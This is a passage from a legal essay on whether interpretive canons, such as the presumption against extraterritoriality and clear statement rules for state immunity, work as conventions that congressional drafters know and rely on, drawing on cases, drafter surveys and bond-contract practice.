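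The difficulty was the word "jurisdiction", which means a court's power to hear a case. Lower courts had long treated the foreign reach of section 10(b) as a question about their own power. Scalia corrected them in *Morrison*, explaining that the trial court had always had the power to hear the Australians' claim and that the question was whether the statute prohibited what the bank and HomeSide had done. Taken literally, section 929P(b) therefore gave courts a power they already had and left the prohibition as narrow as before. Cleary Gottlieb's *Tenth Circuit Affirms Ruling Allowing SEC to Bring Securities Fraud Claims* describes this as a mismatch between the ruling and the statute, which left it unclear whether Congress had revived the test.

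The drafters had a good excuse, because they used the courts' own word, "jurisdiction," and the Supreme Court changed the vocabulary when the bill was almost finished. Proskauer's *First Appellate Decision Holds That SEC Can Bring Extraterritorial Enforcement Action*, a law firm's account, explains that the first versions of the provision predated *Morrison*. They responded to the Second Circuit, which had urged Congress to clarify the courts' "jurisdiction" over foreign transactions. The conference report, which contains the text that House and Senate negotiators agreed on, came out five days after *Morrison*.

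In 2019, the Tenth Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on the provision, in *SEC v. Scoville*. Charles Scoville ran a website called Traffic Monsoon from his apartment in Utah. For $50, members could buy a package of internet advertising that also entitled them to a share of the company's revenue, up to $55. The SEC called this a Ponzi scheme, in which earlier investors receive the money of later ones. Members had spent $173 million of new money on the packages, and people outside the United States had bought 90% of them. Scoville argued that American securities law did not cover those foreign sales.

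Two of the three judges held that it did, because Scoville had done so much of the work in Utah. Simpson Thacher's *Tenth Circuit Pursuant to Section 929P(b) of the Dodd Frank Act* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Congress had "affirmatively and unmistakably" extended the law abroad in SEC cases. Courts normally assume that Congress knows the Supreme Court's decisions, but according to Proskauer, the court thought it more reasonable here to assume that *Morrison* had come too late for Congress to react. It compared a last-minute redraft to turning a battleship around to pick up a lifejacket. The trial court, as Simpson Thacher reports, had also refused to presume that Congress meant the provision to have no effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Tenth Circuit Extends SEC's Geographic Reach. Just How Far Is Uncertain* (2019) notes that the majority relied only on conduct in the United States.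 It did not decide whether the SEC can sue over foreign conduct that merely has effects there.

The Tenth Circuit was probably right about what Congress wanted, but it reached that conclusion by inferring what the drafters were thinking in June 2010, an inquiry that a stable background is supposed to make unnecessary. "Unmistakably" also overstates the clarity of a provision whose effect lawyers had been debating for more than eight years. A drafter can opt out of the presumption in one sentence, but only if courts recognize it as opting out.

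### Why either rule could work

Research on coordination is the source of the idea that a convention can work because people expect it to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone they could not communicate with. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person picked the place and time they expected the other person to pick.

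The philosopher David Lewis developed this into a general account in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a pattern of behavior is a convention if almost everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone wants to follow it provided that the others do. There must also be another pattern that people would have followed just as willingly if they had expected it instead. Driving on the right meets this definition, because driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it but is dangerous when everyone else drives on the right.

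The same reasoning can apply to statutes that do not mention foreign conduct. Suppose courts read silence as covering domestic conduct only. A drafter who wants to cover foreign conduct adds "including conduct outside the United States", and a drafter who doesn't adds nothing. If courts instead read silence as covering the whole world, the drafter who wants to cover only domestic conduct adds "within the United States", and the other adds nothing. Each drafter gets the intended statute under either rule, but can get the wrong one if the judge follows a different rule or guesses.

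Scalia put this in legal terms in *Finley v. United States* (1989). Barbara Finley's husband and two of her children died when their plane hit power lines near San Diego. She had to sue the federal government in federal court, and she wanted to sue the city and the power company in the same case. Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the statute gave federal courts no power over those extra defendants. He added that Congress could change this, which it did the following year. In a sentence that Eskridge and Frickey quote, he wrote that it was "of paramount importance" for Congress to legislate against a background of clear interpretive rules, so that it would know the effect of its words.

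Eskridge and Frickey developed the argument for canons in general, describing them as part of an "interpretive regime", a set of background norms that lets lower courts, agencies and citizens know how the Supreme Court will read statutes. No legislature can foresee every question or agree on every answer. If the parties to a legislative bargain know how courts will fill the gaps, they can leave more unsaid, and Congress can pass more statutes with less effort. Courts need only choose a rule for each gap and stick to it, even if it is not the best one. Even if critics are right that *expressio unius* is unrealistic, drafters who know that the Court usually respects it also know to make their lists complete.

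The argument depends on three conditions. Drafters must know the rule, since a drafter who doesn't know it will not add the words it requires. Courts must apply it consistently. And opting out must be easy, or drafters will foresee how courts will misread them but be unable to prevent it.

Eskridge and Frickey admit that the traffic analogy fits rules of grammar and word choice best. Nobody gains much from reading a comma one way or the other, but a substantive canon gives one side in Congress an advantage. They point out that the presumption against applying statutes retroactively makes it systematically harder for Congress to deal with past conduct. The presumption against extraterritoriality has a similar effect. A senator who wants a fraud statute to cover sales in Sydney has to find votes for additional words, while an opponent only has to keep those words out. The opposite presumption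 might be just as clear to drafters, but it would affect investors in Sydney differently.

### How many drafters have to know the rule

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. Let *k* be the share of drafters who know a rule and *c* the share of cases in which courts apply it. Among the drafters who do not know the rule, let *p* be the share who happened to want the result it gives. Assume that courts understand informed drafters correctly whenever they apply the rule and misunderstand them otherwise.

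Courts read an uninformed drafter correctly in two situations. Either the rule suits her and the court applies it, or the rule does not suit her and the court fails to apply it. The share of correct readings is therefore

*kc* + (1 − *k*)[*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

Suppose the rule suits 60% of uninformed drafters and courts apply it 90% of the time. If half of 100 drafters know the rule, courts read 45 of those 50 correctly. Of the other 50, the rule suits 30, and courts read 27 of them correctly. Courts also read two of the remaining 20 correctly by not applying the rule. The total is 74 correct readings out of 100.

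Judges could instead try to work out in each case what the drafter probably wanted. If they succeed 70% of the time, the rule does better only when more than three in eight drafters know it (*k* > 0.375). The table shows how that threshold changes with the other numbers.

| Share of uninformed drafters the rule suits (*p*) | How often courts apply it (*c*) | Correct readings if no drafter knows the rule | Correct readings if every drafter knows it | Share who must know it to beat guessing that is right 70% of the time |
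|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 58% | 90% | more than 37.5% |
| 40% (the opposite rule) | 90% | 42% | 90% | more than 58% |
| 60% | 70% | 54% | 70% | impossible |
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 90% | none |

The first two rows reproduce the traffic analogy. When every drafter knows the rule, the opposite rule works equally well, because *p* drops out of the formula. When some do not, the rule that matches their habits works better. In the third row, courts apply the rule only 70% of the time, and educating drafters cannot make it better than guessing. In the last row, the rule fits uninformed drafters so well that nobody has to know it, and the predictive justification is enough.

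The formula assumes that informed drafters can always opt out. If half of the informed drafters whom the rule does not suit can't get the necessary words into the bill, the share of drafters who must know the rule doubles to 75% in the first row. A defender could answer that if Congress would not vote for the words, it never agreed to what those drafters wanted. But the calculation is about drafters, not Congress as a body.

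The calculation also counts every misreading as equally harmful and leaves out effects on the public. A rule that identifies what drafters meant slightly less often than guessing might still be worth having if it let companies know the law without going to court. Whether real drafters learn such rules is a factual question that cannot be determined from the formula.

### Whether judges behave like drivers

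Gluck and Bressman challenge the second condition when they complain that judges apply canons inconsistently. Most drafters who commented on the survey's questions about canons also said that canons were useful only if Congress used them too or if courts applied them consistently.

The obvious reply is that courts should become more consistent, and *Morrison* was an attempt to make them so. Eskridge and Frickey were optimistic about this in 1994. They listed the rules and presumptions that the Court had used over the previous eight terms in an appendix, and thought that an attentive Congress should find them helpful. But their list does not show how often the Court passed over each canon when it could have applied, and the argument depends on that number.

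A second complaint is that the canons contradict each other, so a court can follow them and still reach either result. Karl Llewellyn, a law professor, made this charge famous in 1950 with a table that paired canons with opposing canons as "thrusts" and "parries". *Late-Stage Textualism* (Doerfler 2021) gives several of the pairs. Llewellyn paired the rule that courts must give effect to every word with the rule that they may ignore words the legislature put in by mistake, and *expressio unius* with the maxim that a statute may mention some cases only as examples. Canons also conflicted in the dispute over Title VII, where the rule against superfluities, applied to the exemption for noncitizens abroad, supported Boureslan, and the presumption against extraterritoriality supported his employer.

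Eskridge and Frickey reply that the Court knows about Llewellyn's criticism and can repair the conflicts between canons. Their example is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), in which Justice Stevens acknowledged that the Court had made seemingly contradictory statements about whether new statutes apply to past events. He reconciled the statements and announced a strong presumption that new statutes do not apply to past events. This is a good answer for retroactivity, but courts would have to do the same work for many other pairs of canons.

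Textualists instead reply that canons are generalizations about how people use words, with many exceptions, and that generalizations can support different readings without contradicting each other. This preserves the canons as evidence of meaning but makes them less useful as conventions, because a drafter cannot rely on a rule that yields whenever a judge thinks the context supports another reading. Doerfler finds a similar tension in textualism itself, since textualists stress how much meaning depends on context but also promise predictable results. He cites Anita Krishnakumar's research on conflicting canons in recent Supreme Court cases, which found evidence that canons do not stop justices from voting for the policies they prefer.

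A choice of interpretive method does not bind later judges as precedent. This is a problem for the defense because judges lack the incentive that lets Lewis's conventions work without enforcement. Drivers keep to the right because they would crash if they didn't, but a judge who ignores a canon gets the result she thinks best in the case before her, and any confusion falls on drafters and other litigants. The Second Circuit put the presumption aside in 1968, and the Supreme Court did not object until 2010. The Court can lower this risk for a particular canon by announcing that it applies in all cases, as it did in *Morrison*. It has done this for few canons, and a later Court can reverse the decision.

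Gluck and Bressman also ask who is coordinating with whom. Rules that suit professional drafters might not suit the public, and perhaps the canons only coordinate judges with each other. Foreign governments are a reasonable answer for the presumption against extraterritoriality. Australia, France and the United Kingdom filed briefs supporting the bank in *Morrison*. They regulate their own stock markets and have an interest in knowing where American law stops, whether or not the drafters of American statutes think about it. People outside the courts are less likely to arrange their affairs around the rule of the last antecedent.

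### Whether a background rule is part of what Congress said

Even if a canon coordinates people well, a textualist judge claims to apply only what Congress enacted, so she has to explain why a rule that judges made should affect what the text means. The usual explanation, which Scalia gave and Manning developed, is that a settled canon becomes part of the background against which Congress writes. Informed readers know the canon and know that Congress knows it, so it shapes what they understand the words to mean.

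Eidelson and Stephenson (2023), in *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism*, call this the "bootstrapping argument" and reject it for most substantive canons. They point out that courts often apply recent canons to older statutes, which Congress could not have written with those canons in mind. In 2022, for example, the Court relied on the major questions doctrine to interpret a part of the Clean Air Act that Congress had last amended in 1990. They also argue that the defense fails if drafters don't know the canons. If you send a friend a code book and learn that he never read it, you would be foolish to go on decoding his letters with it.

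These objections do not rule out relying on an old and famous canon, so the critics add a deeper objection. Suppose one parent wants to eat dinner at 6:15 and the other at 6:30. Both know that their son always arrives fifteen minutes late, and they agree to tell him "dinner at 6:15". The second parent expects to eat at 6:30, but the instruction still means 6:15, and if the boy decides to obey his parents, he should come then. Similarly, Congress may know that courts will narrow a statute to protect some value of their own, and may even count on it, without telling them to do so. A court that decides to follow the text faithfully would then have to stop narrowing it.

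This is a serious problem for textualists but a smaller one for the coordination argument. A judge who thinks people should be able to rely on settled practice can accept that "6:15" means 6:15 and still want the boy to arrive when everyone expects him. Eidelson and Stephenson anticipate this reply and say that such a judge has found a reason to depart from textualism, much like the reason for following a mistaken precedent. That seems right, and it means that Scalia could not defend the canons as a stable background and also claim to be only reading the text.

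Eidelson and Stephenson make a possible exception for the presumption against extraterritoriality. When a shop advertises that "Everything Is On Sale", customers understand that the cash register is not included. Readers may likewise understand that when Congress forbids "any person" to do something, it means people in the United States. On this account the presumption needs no bootstrapping, because it describes how people would read the statute if no court had ever announced a canon. It would belong in the last row of the table, among rules that work even for drafters who do not know them. But they find it harder to justify more detailed versions of the presumption, which depend on what Congress probably wanted a particular statute to cover. Justifying *Morrison* may require such a version, since much of the alleged fraud took place in Florida and common sense does little to settle whether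 that counts as domestic.

MacPhee, in *The Textualist Basis for Substantive Canons*, tries to save more of the canons. He argues that the law is the text as a reasonable reader understands it, so it makes no difference what Congress knew about the canons. Any value a reasonable reader would bring to the text is part of its context, and a textualist must consider it. He models his argument on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's defense of the major questions doctrine, in which a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun has not authorized a road trip to a theme park. MacPhee accuses Eidelson and Stephenson of treating Congress as a person with hidden thoughts, which textualists refuse to do.

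The accusation is not quite fair, because Eidelson and Stephenson also ask what a reasonable reader would understand. They argue that the babysitter can draw on her sense of what parents normally allow only because she trusts that the parent shares it and expects her to use it. MacPhee himself says the speaker matters to a text's meaning. He is also more cautious than his title suggests. He does not rely on a canon's age but wants a separate defense for each canon on historical, constitutional and common-sense grounds, and he expects most substantive canons to fail.

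MacPhee's approach makes the survey of drafters irrelevant, but it requires showing that reasonable readers bring these values to a statute. That is plausible for the assumption that American law usually applies only within the United States, which many people would make without a lawyer's help. It is less plausible for the federalism canon, which MacPhee also defends. Few people who read that "any recipient" of federal money must pay damages for discrimination would suppose that "any" excludes the states.

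## Suits against states: do drafters adapt to what courts require?

The arguments from discipline and from coordination both assume that drafters learn what courts require. For most canons such learning is hard to observe, because one can rarely tell from a statute's text whether its drafter had a canon in mind. Suits against states are an exception, because the Supreme Court has required unmistakable wording for them since 1985, and anyone can check whether and when Congress supplied it. Some of the best evidence comes from a dispute in which courts had to decide whether people could sue states under a statute that forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money.

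States have an immunity from suit that courts derive from the Eleventh Amendment. The amendment mentions only suits by citizens of other states or of foreign countries, but the Supreme Court has long extended the immunity to suits by a state's own citizens. A state can waive the immunity, and Congress can remove it when enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees the equal protection of the laws. The clear statement rule determines how plainly Congress must state its intent to remove it.

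### A job at a state hospital

In 1978 Atascadero State Hospital in California refused to hire Douglas Scanlon, who had diabetes and no sight in one eye, as a student assistant in recreational therapy. He sued, alleging that the hospital had rejected him solely because of his disabilities. He relied on section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which prohibits discrimination against disabled people in "any program or activity receiving Federal financial assistance". A related section gave victims a remedy against any recipient of that aid.

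In *Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Eleventh Amendment barred Scanlon's suit. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that Congress can remove a state's immunity only by making its intention "unmistakably clear in the language of the statute". Language covering recipients of federal money in general did not meet this test, even though much of that money goes to state programs. Powell thought the rule protected the constitutional balance between the states and the federal government. He added that judges should insist on the clearest evidence before concluding that Congress has expanded the courts' power.

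Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that ordinary canons were enough to find out what Congress wanted. He thought the Court had designed its special rule to keep "disfavored suits" out of federal court. He had good evidence about section 504, because Senator Hubert Humphrey, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, had pointed to a lawsuit against a state institution to show why the country needed the law.

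Nine members of Congress had supported Scanlon in a brief, *Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon Brief Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent* (1984). One was Senator Alan Cranston, a principal author of section 504. About sixteen months after the ruling, Congress passed an amendment that now appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil rights remedies equalization* (2023). Under it, a state "shall not be immune under the Eleventh Amendment" from suits under section 504, three other named laws, and any other federal statute that prohibits discrimination by recipients of federal money. According to a Senate report that Brennan later quoted, the Court had "misinterpreted congressional intent".

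The amendment covers only violations that occurred at least partly after October 21, 1986, so it did not help Scanlon. He had sued for more than five years over a job he was refused in 1978, and he lost a claim that Congress later said it had never meant to deny him. The Congress of 1986 is not the best authority on what the Congress of 1973 meant, but Humphrey's remarks support its account.

### A rule from 1985 and a statute from 1975

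Four years later the Court applied the same test to special education. Alex Muth, a boy with a learning disability, attended public school in Pennsylvania until 1983, when his father, Russell, challenged the school district's plan for his education and moved him to a private school. The Education of the Handicapped Act gave Russell the right to a hearing and then to sue. The hearing process took over a year. A federal judge found the district's revised plan adequate, but he ordered the district and the state to reimburse a year's tuition because faulty procedures had caused the delay.

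In *Dellmuth v. Muth* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held, again by five votes to four, that the state was immune. The Act refers to states throughout and makes them responsible for supervising local programs and sometimes for teaching disabled children directly. Justice Anthony Kennedy conceded that this made states "logical defendants" and supported an inference that Congress had meant them to pay damages, but he held that an inference was not enough. He also refused to consider legislative history, reasoning that a court does not need it when the text is unmistakably clear and that it cannot help when the text is unclear.

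A court that rules this way is not trying to predict what Congress meant. Kennedy, who preferred to err in favor of the states, came close to admitting this when he wrote that "imperfect confidence will not suffice" where the constitutional concerns are so serious.

Brennan's best objection was that *Atascadero* applied a stricter test to a part of the Act that Congress had passed ten years earlier, in 1975. The Court was then willing to infer Congress's intention from a statute's structure and to consult its legislative history. Brennan wrote that Congress could have foreseen the stricter test only with "a particularly effective crystal ball". He disliked the rule in any case, but thought it much worse to apply it to old statutes than to announce it for future ones.

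Kennedy called this complaint "unrealistic and cynical". He found it hard to believe that a Congress "taking careful stock" of state immunity law would "drop coy hints" without making its intention plain. This does not answer Brennan, because a Congress that took careful stock of the law in 1975 would have found that hints could be enough.

Kennedy, writing for the majority, also compared the Education of the Handicapped Act with the 1986 amendment, which had repaired a different statute, and concluded that the contrast only underscored the older Act's lack of a clear statement. Brennan expressed amazement, because Congress had written the 1986 sentence in response to what the Court demanded in 1985, so the absence of a similar sentence from a 1975 statute was no evidence of what Congress wanted in 1975.

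Muth's own loss may have been small. The trial judge had made the district and the state jointly and severally liable, which normally lets the winner collect the whole sum from either, and the district had not asked the Supreme Court to review its share of the judgment. But the district could no longer share the bill with the state. Mirga (1989), in *States Are Held Immune From Spec.-Ed. Suits*, reported experts' concern that the decision would burden local education agencies financially and make it harder for parents to recover damages. Parents whose children the state taught directly had the most to lose because, as Brennan pointed out, the state might be the only party they could sue.

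Congress again took about sixteen months to respond. The *Education of the Handicapped Act Amendments of 1990* reused the 1986 sentence almost word for word, providing that a state "shall not be immune under the eleventh amendment" from suits under the Act. A federal appeals court, in *Little Rock School District v. Mauney*, later called Congress's intention "patent", and the provision is still in the U.S. Code. But it covers only violations that occurred at least partly after October 30, 1990, so families still could not make a state pay in federal court for earlier ones.

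### Repairing statutes and anticipating rules

Drafters could adapt to a clear statement rule by putting the required words into a new statute before anyone sues. Congress could also repair an old statute after somebody loses a suit, or hire and train people who know what courts require. The disability cases are good evidence that Congress repairs statutes, but not that drafters anticipate the rule.

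The repairs were fairly quick. Mirga reported that within a week of *Dellmuth*, committee staff said they might consider an amendment. The committees could add it to a bill they were already preparing to renew the Act, much as Congress had a civil rights bill under way when it reversed the ruling against Ali Boureslan. Gluck and Bressman suggest in a footnote that clear statement rules may work mainly through such repairs, after interest groups bring a defeat to Congress's attention, but they add that somebody still needs to verify this. The two disability amendments fit the suggestion, but people with disabilities had organized advocates and sympathetic senators, which other losing parties may lack.

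Congress missed an obvious chance to anticipate *Dellmuth* in 1986, when it amended the Education of the Handicapped Act itself so that parents who won could recover their lawyers' fees. *Atascadero* had been decided a year earlier, and a House report on the bill was written on the assumption that parents could sue state agencies. But Congress did not add the words that the Court had said it needed. Perhaps staff were relying on the general amendment of the same year, which covers "any other" law against discrimination by recipients of federal money. If so, they took a risk, because a court could easily decide that a law guaranteeing children an education is not a law against discrimination.

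The survey of drafters, taken a quarter-century later, gives little reason to think that drafters had become better at anticipating what courts require. Six respondents could name a real clear statement rule, but together they named only three, one of which was state immunity. Only 22% of all respondents thought that courts relied on clear statement rules more than on other canons.

These answers may understate how often drafters comply. Someone who wants to make states liable can copy the sentence from the 1986 or 1990 amendment without knowing why it is there. Congress also wrote plainly about states in other fields. On the day of the *Dellmuth* decision, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law on toxic waste, as Congress had amended it in 1986, clearly made states liable for damages. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report (H. Rept. 101-887)* (1990) describes a bill to "clarify" that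 people can sue states for infringing copyright. But Congress amended the waste law after an appeals court had found it unclear, and the copyright bill was also a repair to an existing law. Although the copyright provision was clear, the Court held in 2020 that Congress had lacked the power to remove the states' immunity in that way.

### What changed in the drafting offices

Individual drafters are replaced over time, so a survey of what they know could miss changes in the institution. In *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting*, Shobe (2014) argues that Congress has become much better at writing statutes since 1970, and that courts should therefore read old and new ones differently. He interned in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel in 2010, and the next year he interviewed two of its lawyers, three committee staff members and two lawyers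 at the Congressional Research Service.

Between 1975 and 2011, the House drafting office grew from 14 lawyers to 47 and the Senate office from 11 to 35. New lawyers usually arrive straight from law school, learn from a senior colleague and stay for more than twenty-five years. The House drafters told Shobe that "essentially all" legislation passes through these offices. If they are right, a court that wanted Congress to learn a rule in 2011 would have needed to reach only the 82 lawyers in them.

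Shobe also searched the public laws of selected years for phrases that introduce definitions and exceptions. The table adds a rate per 100 pages to his counts.

| Year | Pages of public laws | Defined terms | Defined terms per 100 pages | Exception sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1,086 | 285 | 26 | 9 |
| 1981 | 1,730 | 542 | 31 | 12 |
| 1989 | 2,524 | 841 | 33 | 110 |
| 1997 | 2,692 | 1,074 | 40 | 139 |
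| 2005 | 3,620 | 1,601 | 44 | 116 |
| 2009 | 3,496 | 1,435 | 41 | 126 |

The number of defined terms rose fivefold between 1973 and 2009, but the laws also became more than three times as long. The number per page still rose by a little more than half.

Drafters have adapted in one way to a canon they reject. They don't use dictionaries themselves, but they push for definitions partly because they know that a court may otherwise turn to a dictionary. They told Shobe about a Nebraska law that let parents leave a "child" at a hospital without fear of prosecution. The law was meant for newborns but did not define the word, and parents from around the country left children of all ages, including teenagers.

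The courts' influence explains at most part of the increase. The drafting offices began to expand after Congress reorganized in 1970, a decade before textualism became influential. Shobe thinks judges paid closer attention to text partly because it had become clearer and more detailed.

The drafters' own books are more direct evidence that they pay attention to courts. A senior legislative drafter's 1992 reference book gave two pages to the rules of interpretation. When the head of the House office updated it in 2008, the main substantive change was a new chapter on interpretation that covered the canons. Younger drafters have also usually taken a law school course on legislation, unlike most of their senior colleagues.

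Even so, the drafters told Shobe that they put clarity and consistency ahead of any canon. They take a canon into account if courts seem to apply it consistently and doing so won't make the text worse. Clear statement rules should meet these conditions, since a drafter who cares about clarity has good reason to specify whether people can sue a state once she thinks of the question. House drafters already ask a bill's sponsors what should happen if someone does not follow the policy, and they could ask about states at the same time.

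Shobe's evidence on attitudes comes from seven people, some of whom were describing their own office, where Shobe had also worked. He checked their accounts against public documents where he could. The staffing figures, the word counts and the two editions of the book do not depend on anyone's opinion of the office.

### What drafters said they would do

In Gluck and Bressman's survey, 81% of respondents said that more consistent courts would make a difference to their drafting. One commented, "It's a conversation between Congress and the courts."

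Shobe quotes a slightly different version of the result from their second article, in which 81% said that knowing the Court applies certain rules consistently "would or does" affect how they draft. The figure combines drafters who already adjust their wording with drafters who expect they would if courts were consistent, without separating the two groups. It does show that most drafters do not regard the courts' rules as irrelevant. But the second group is predicting its own behavior, and people's predictions about themselves are often too generous.

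Clear statement rules offer a partial test of whether drafters adapt when courts are consistent. Scholars usually say that courts apply these rules more consistently than ordinary presumptions, but the rules are among the canons that drafters know least. Perhaps courts have been less consistent than scholars suppose. Critics also complain that there are too many clear statement rules and that drafters cannot predict which one a court will use. Or drafters may not follow the case law closely enough to notice when courts are consistent, in which case greater consistency would achieve little unless somebody told them about it.

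### Rulings meant to provoke an answer

In *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, the law professor Einer Elhauge (2002) defends such canons without assuming that drafters know them in advance. Many canons lead to results that the legislature probably did not want, and judges who apply them invite the legislature to override their decisions. Elhauge argues that this is sometimes useful because it provokes the legislature into saying what it wants. If judges can't tell what Congress wants, they can choose the reading that Congress is more likely to correct if it is wrong, and the correction will settle the matter better than a guess would.

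He does not recommend this for every unclear statute. In a companion article, *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (2002), he argues that courts should often estimate what the legislature would be able to enact and choose the reading likely to disappoint it least. Elhauge (2007) wrote that the conflicts between canons, which Llewellyn had mocked, reflect the difference between cases where courts should estimate what the legislature would enact and those where they should provoke it. He developed the theory in a book, *Statutory Default Rules* (2008).

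A court that misreads more statutes can still leave fewer errors in place if its mistakes provoke Congress to correct them. Suppose 100 statutes leave it unclear whether people can sue a state, and Congress wanted to allow suits under 60 of them. A court that always allows suits will misread 40 statutes, and a court that never does will misread 60. If advocates for people whose suits were barred persuade Congress to correct half of the 60 errors, while states get only a tenth of the 40 corrected, the court that never allows suits ends up with 30 uncorrected errors and the other court with 36.

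If Congress corrects only a tenth of the errors in either direction, the state-immunity rule leaves 54 errors and always allowing suits leaves 36, so the attempt to provoke Congress backfires. It would also backfire if the states were the better lobbyists. If they got half of the 40 errors corrected, a court that always allowed suits would leave only 20. This is a serious problem for using the state-immunity rule to provoke Congress, because states have governors, lobbyists and senators to speak for them. Disability groups did win both amendments, so they had some power, but it is far from obvious that they have better access to Congress than the states do.

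The calculation also leaves out the time before Congress acts. Scanlon and Muth's school district bore part of the cost of finding out what Congress wanted, and neither recovered anything when Congress amended the law. A defender of provocation has to show that learning what Congress wanted was worth that cost. Sixteen months is a short wait for a statute that will last for decades, but each amendment also left other earlier violations uncorrected.

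Congress has also become less likely to override the Court's readings of statutes. The law professor Richard Hasen counted about twelve overrides per two-year Congress between 1975 and 1990, and fewer than three between 2001 and 2012. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge used a broader count in 2014 and found many more overrides in the 1990s, but also a steep fall after 1998. Congress passed both disability amendments while it was still overriding the Court fairly often.

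When overrides are rare, a court can't learn much from their absence. If Congress had done nothing after *Dellmuth*, it might have been because members agreed with the ruling, because a majority wanted to reverse it but couldn't get a bill past a committee or a filibuster, or because most members had never heard of the case. Elhauge's method works only if judges can tell whether Congress accepts a ruling or is unable to reverse it, and when Congress is divided they often can't.

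### A clause that bond lawyers kept

Congress has many excuses for adapting slowly, including its committees, crowded schedule and need to find votes. Lawyers who write governments' debt contracts have fewer, since they can change a clause in the next contract if their clients agree. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), by the law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, examines how these lawyers responded to an unwelcome ruling.

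Government bonds commonly contain a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), which promises that the debt will rank equally with the borrower's other debts. In 2000 a court in Brussels read such a clause in a Peruvian debt contract to mean that Peru could not pay its other creditors unless it also paid an investment fund that had refused to join a restructuring. Peru settled with the fund. Most lawyers in the field thought the court had misread the clause, and neither borrowers nor ordinary investors wanted that reading. Yet when Gulati and Scott examined more than a thousand government debt contracts, they found that drafters had made almost no attempt to clarify the wording in the great majority of later ones.

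Gulati and Scott also interviewed large numbers of the lawyers involved, many of whom could not explain what the clause was for. Gulati and Scott mostly blame how large law firms work. The firms make money by completing many similar deals quickly, so a lawyer starts from the last contract and has little reason to spend unpaid time improving a standard clause. A lawyer might also worry that new wording would look like an admission that the old wording meant what the Brussels court thought. This worry seems reasonable in light of *Dellmuth*, where the majority treated the improved wording of one statute as evidence against reading another the same way.

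The lawyers changed the clause after a much more expensive defeat. In 2012 a federal judge in New York ordered Argentina not to pay the investors who had accepted its restructured bonds unless it also paid the funds that had refused them. An appeals court upheld the order, and Argentina defaulted in July 2014. The next month the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a model clause stating that equal rank does not require equal payment. The International Monetary Fund endorsed the change, and most new international government bonds soon included similar wording.

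Bond lawyers had known about the problem for more than a decade by then, but now a court with authority over much of the market had adopted the unwelcome reading, a country had defaulted as a result, and a respected body had supplied replacement wording that everyone could adopt at once. Drafters in Congress already have replacement wording in the 1986 sentence, and the legislative counsel's offices could offer it whenever a bill imposes duties on states. But these offices take instructions from members, who sometimes leave a point unclear because they cannot agree on it. In those cases a drafter who knows the rule still can't add the sentence, so the states keep their immunity even though no one voted for it.

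## Private suits and agency deference: when courts change the default after enactment

A drafter who writes with a default in mind can still end up with a statute that courts read differently than intended if they change the default after the bill passes. This happened to the special education law of 1975, which the Supreme Court tested against a clear statement rule from 1985. Two other changes affected much larger areas of law. Courts once let people sue under many statutes that did not mention private suits, and for forty years they accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court has abandoned both practices, and it applies the new rules to statutes Congress wrote under the old ones.

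### Suing under a statute that does not mention suits

A statute may forbid schools or investment funds to do something without specifying who can sue them. If a judge concludes that the people the statute protects can sue anyway, lawyers call this an implied right of action. The Supreme Court's *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd* (2026) quotes the Court's generous 1964 instruction that judges "be alert" to provide whatever remedies a statute's purpose required.

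In *Cannon v. University of Chicago* (1979), Geraldine Cannon alleged that two medical schools had turned her down because she was a woman. She sued under Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money. Title IX let the government cut off a school's funding but did not mention suits by applicants. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, pointed out that Congress had modeled Title IX on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, and that courts had allowed private suits under Title VI by 1972. He presumed that Congress knew this and expected the same treatment for Title IX.

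If he was right, Congress had adapted to the courts by leaving the right to sue out of the text. A later change in the default would then most harm the drafters who had paid attention to the courts. Justice Powell objected in dissent that the Court was substituting its own views about private enforcement for Congress's intent. Justice William Rehnquist voted with the majority but warned Congress to write private rights to sue into the text in future.

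The Court stopped taking this kind of reliance into account in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Martha Sandoval had challenged Alabama's policy of offering its driver's license test only in English, relying on Title VI regulations that barred practices with discriminatory effects. Her side asked the Court to use the approach of 1964, when Congress passed Title VI. Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, refused. He held that a private right must come from the statute's text and structure, and said the Court had "sworn off the habit" of looking further. *Overlooked Temporal Issues in Statutory Interpretation* (Slocum 2008) cites research by Bradford Mank, who found that until 2001 the Court had considered which rule was in force when Congress enacted the statute.

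### Undoing a contract under the Investment Company Act

In *FS Credit*, the 2026 case about investment funds, both sides cited the survey of drafters. Saba Capital buys large stakes in funds it thinks are performing badly and presses them to change. Several funds defended themselves by opting into a Maryland law that limits the votes of shareholders with unusually large holdings. Saba sued in 2023, arguing that the Investment Company Act of 1940 gives every share an equal vote. The SEC is the Act's main enforcer, so Saba had to show that it could sue too. It relied on section 47(b), which concerns contracts that violate the Act.

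In 1940 this section provided that such contracts "shall be void". Congress used the same words in section 215 of the Investment Advisers Act, which it passed at the same time. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 215 implied a right to sue. Someone who has the power to void a contract can ordinarily ask a court to rescind it, which means undoing it and returning what the parties paid, so the Court inferred that Congress had expected such suits. By five votes to four, the Court refused to infer a right to damages as well, because Congress had expressly provided for damages in other securities laws.

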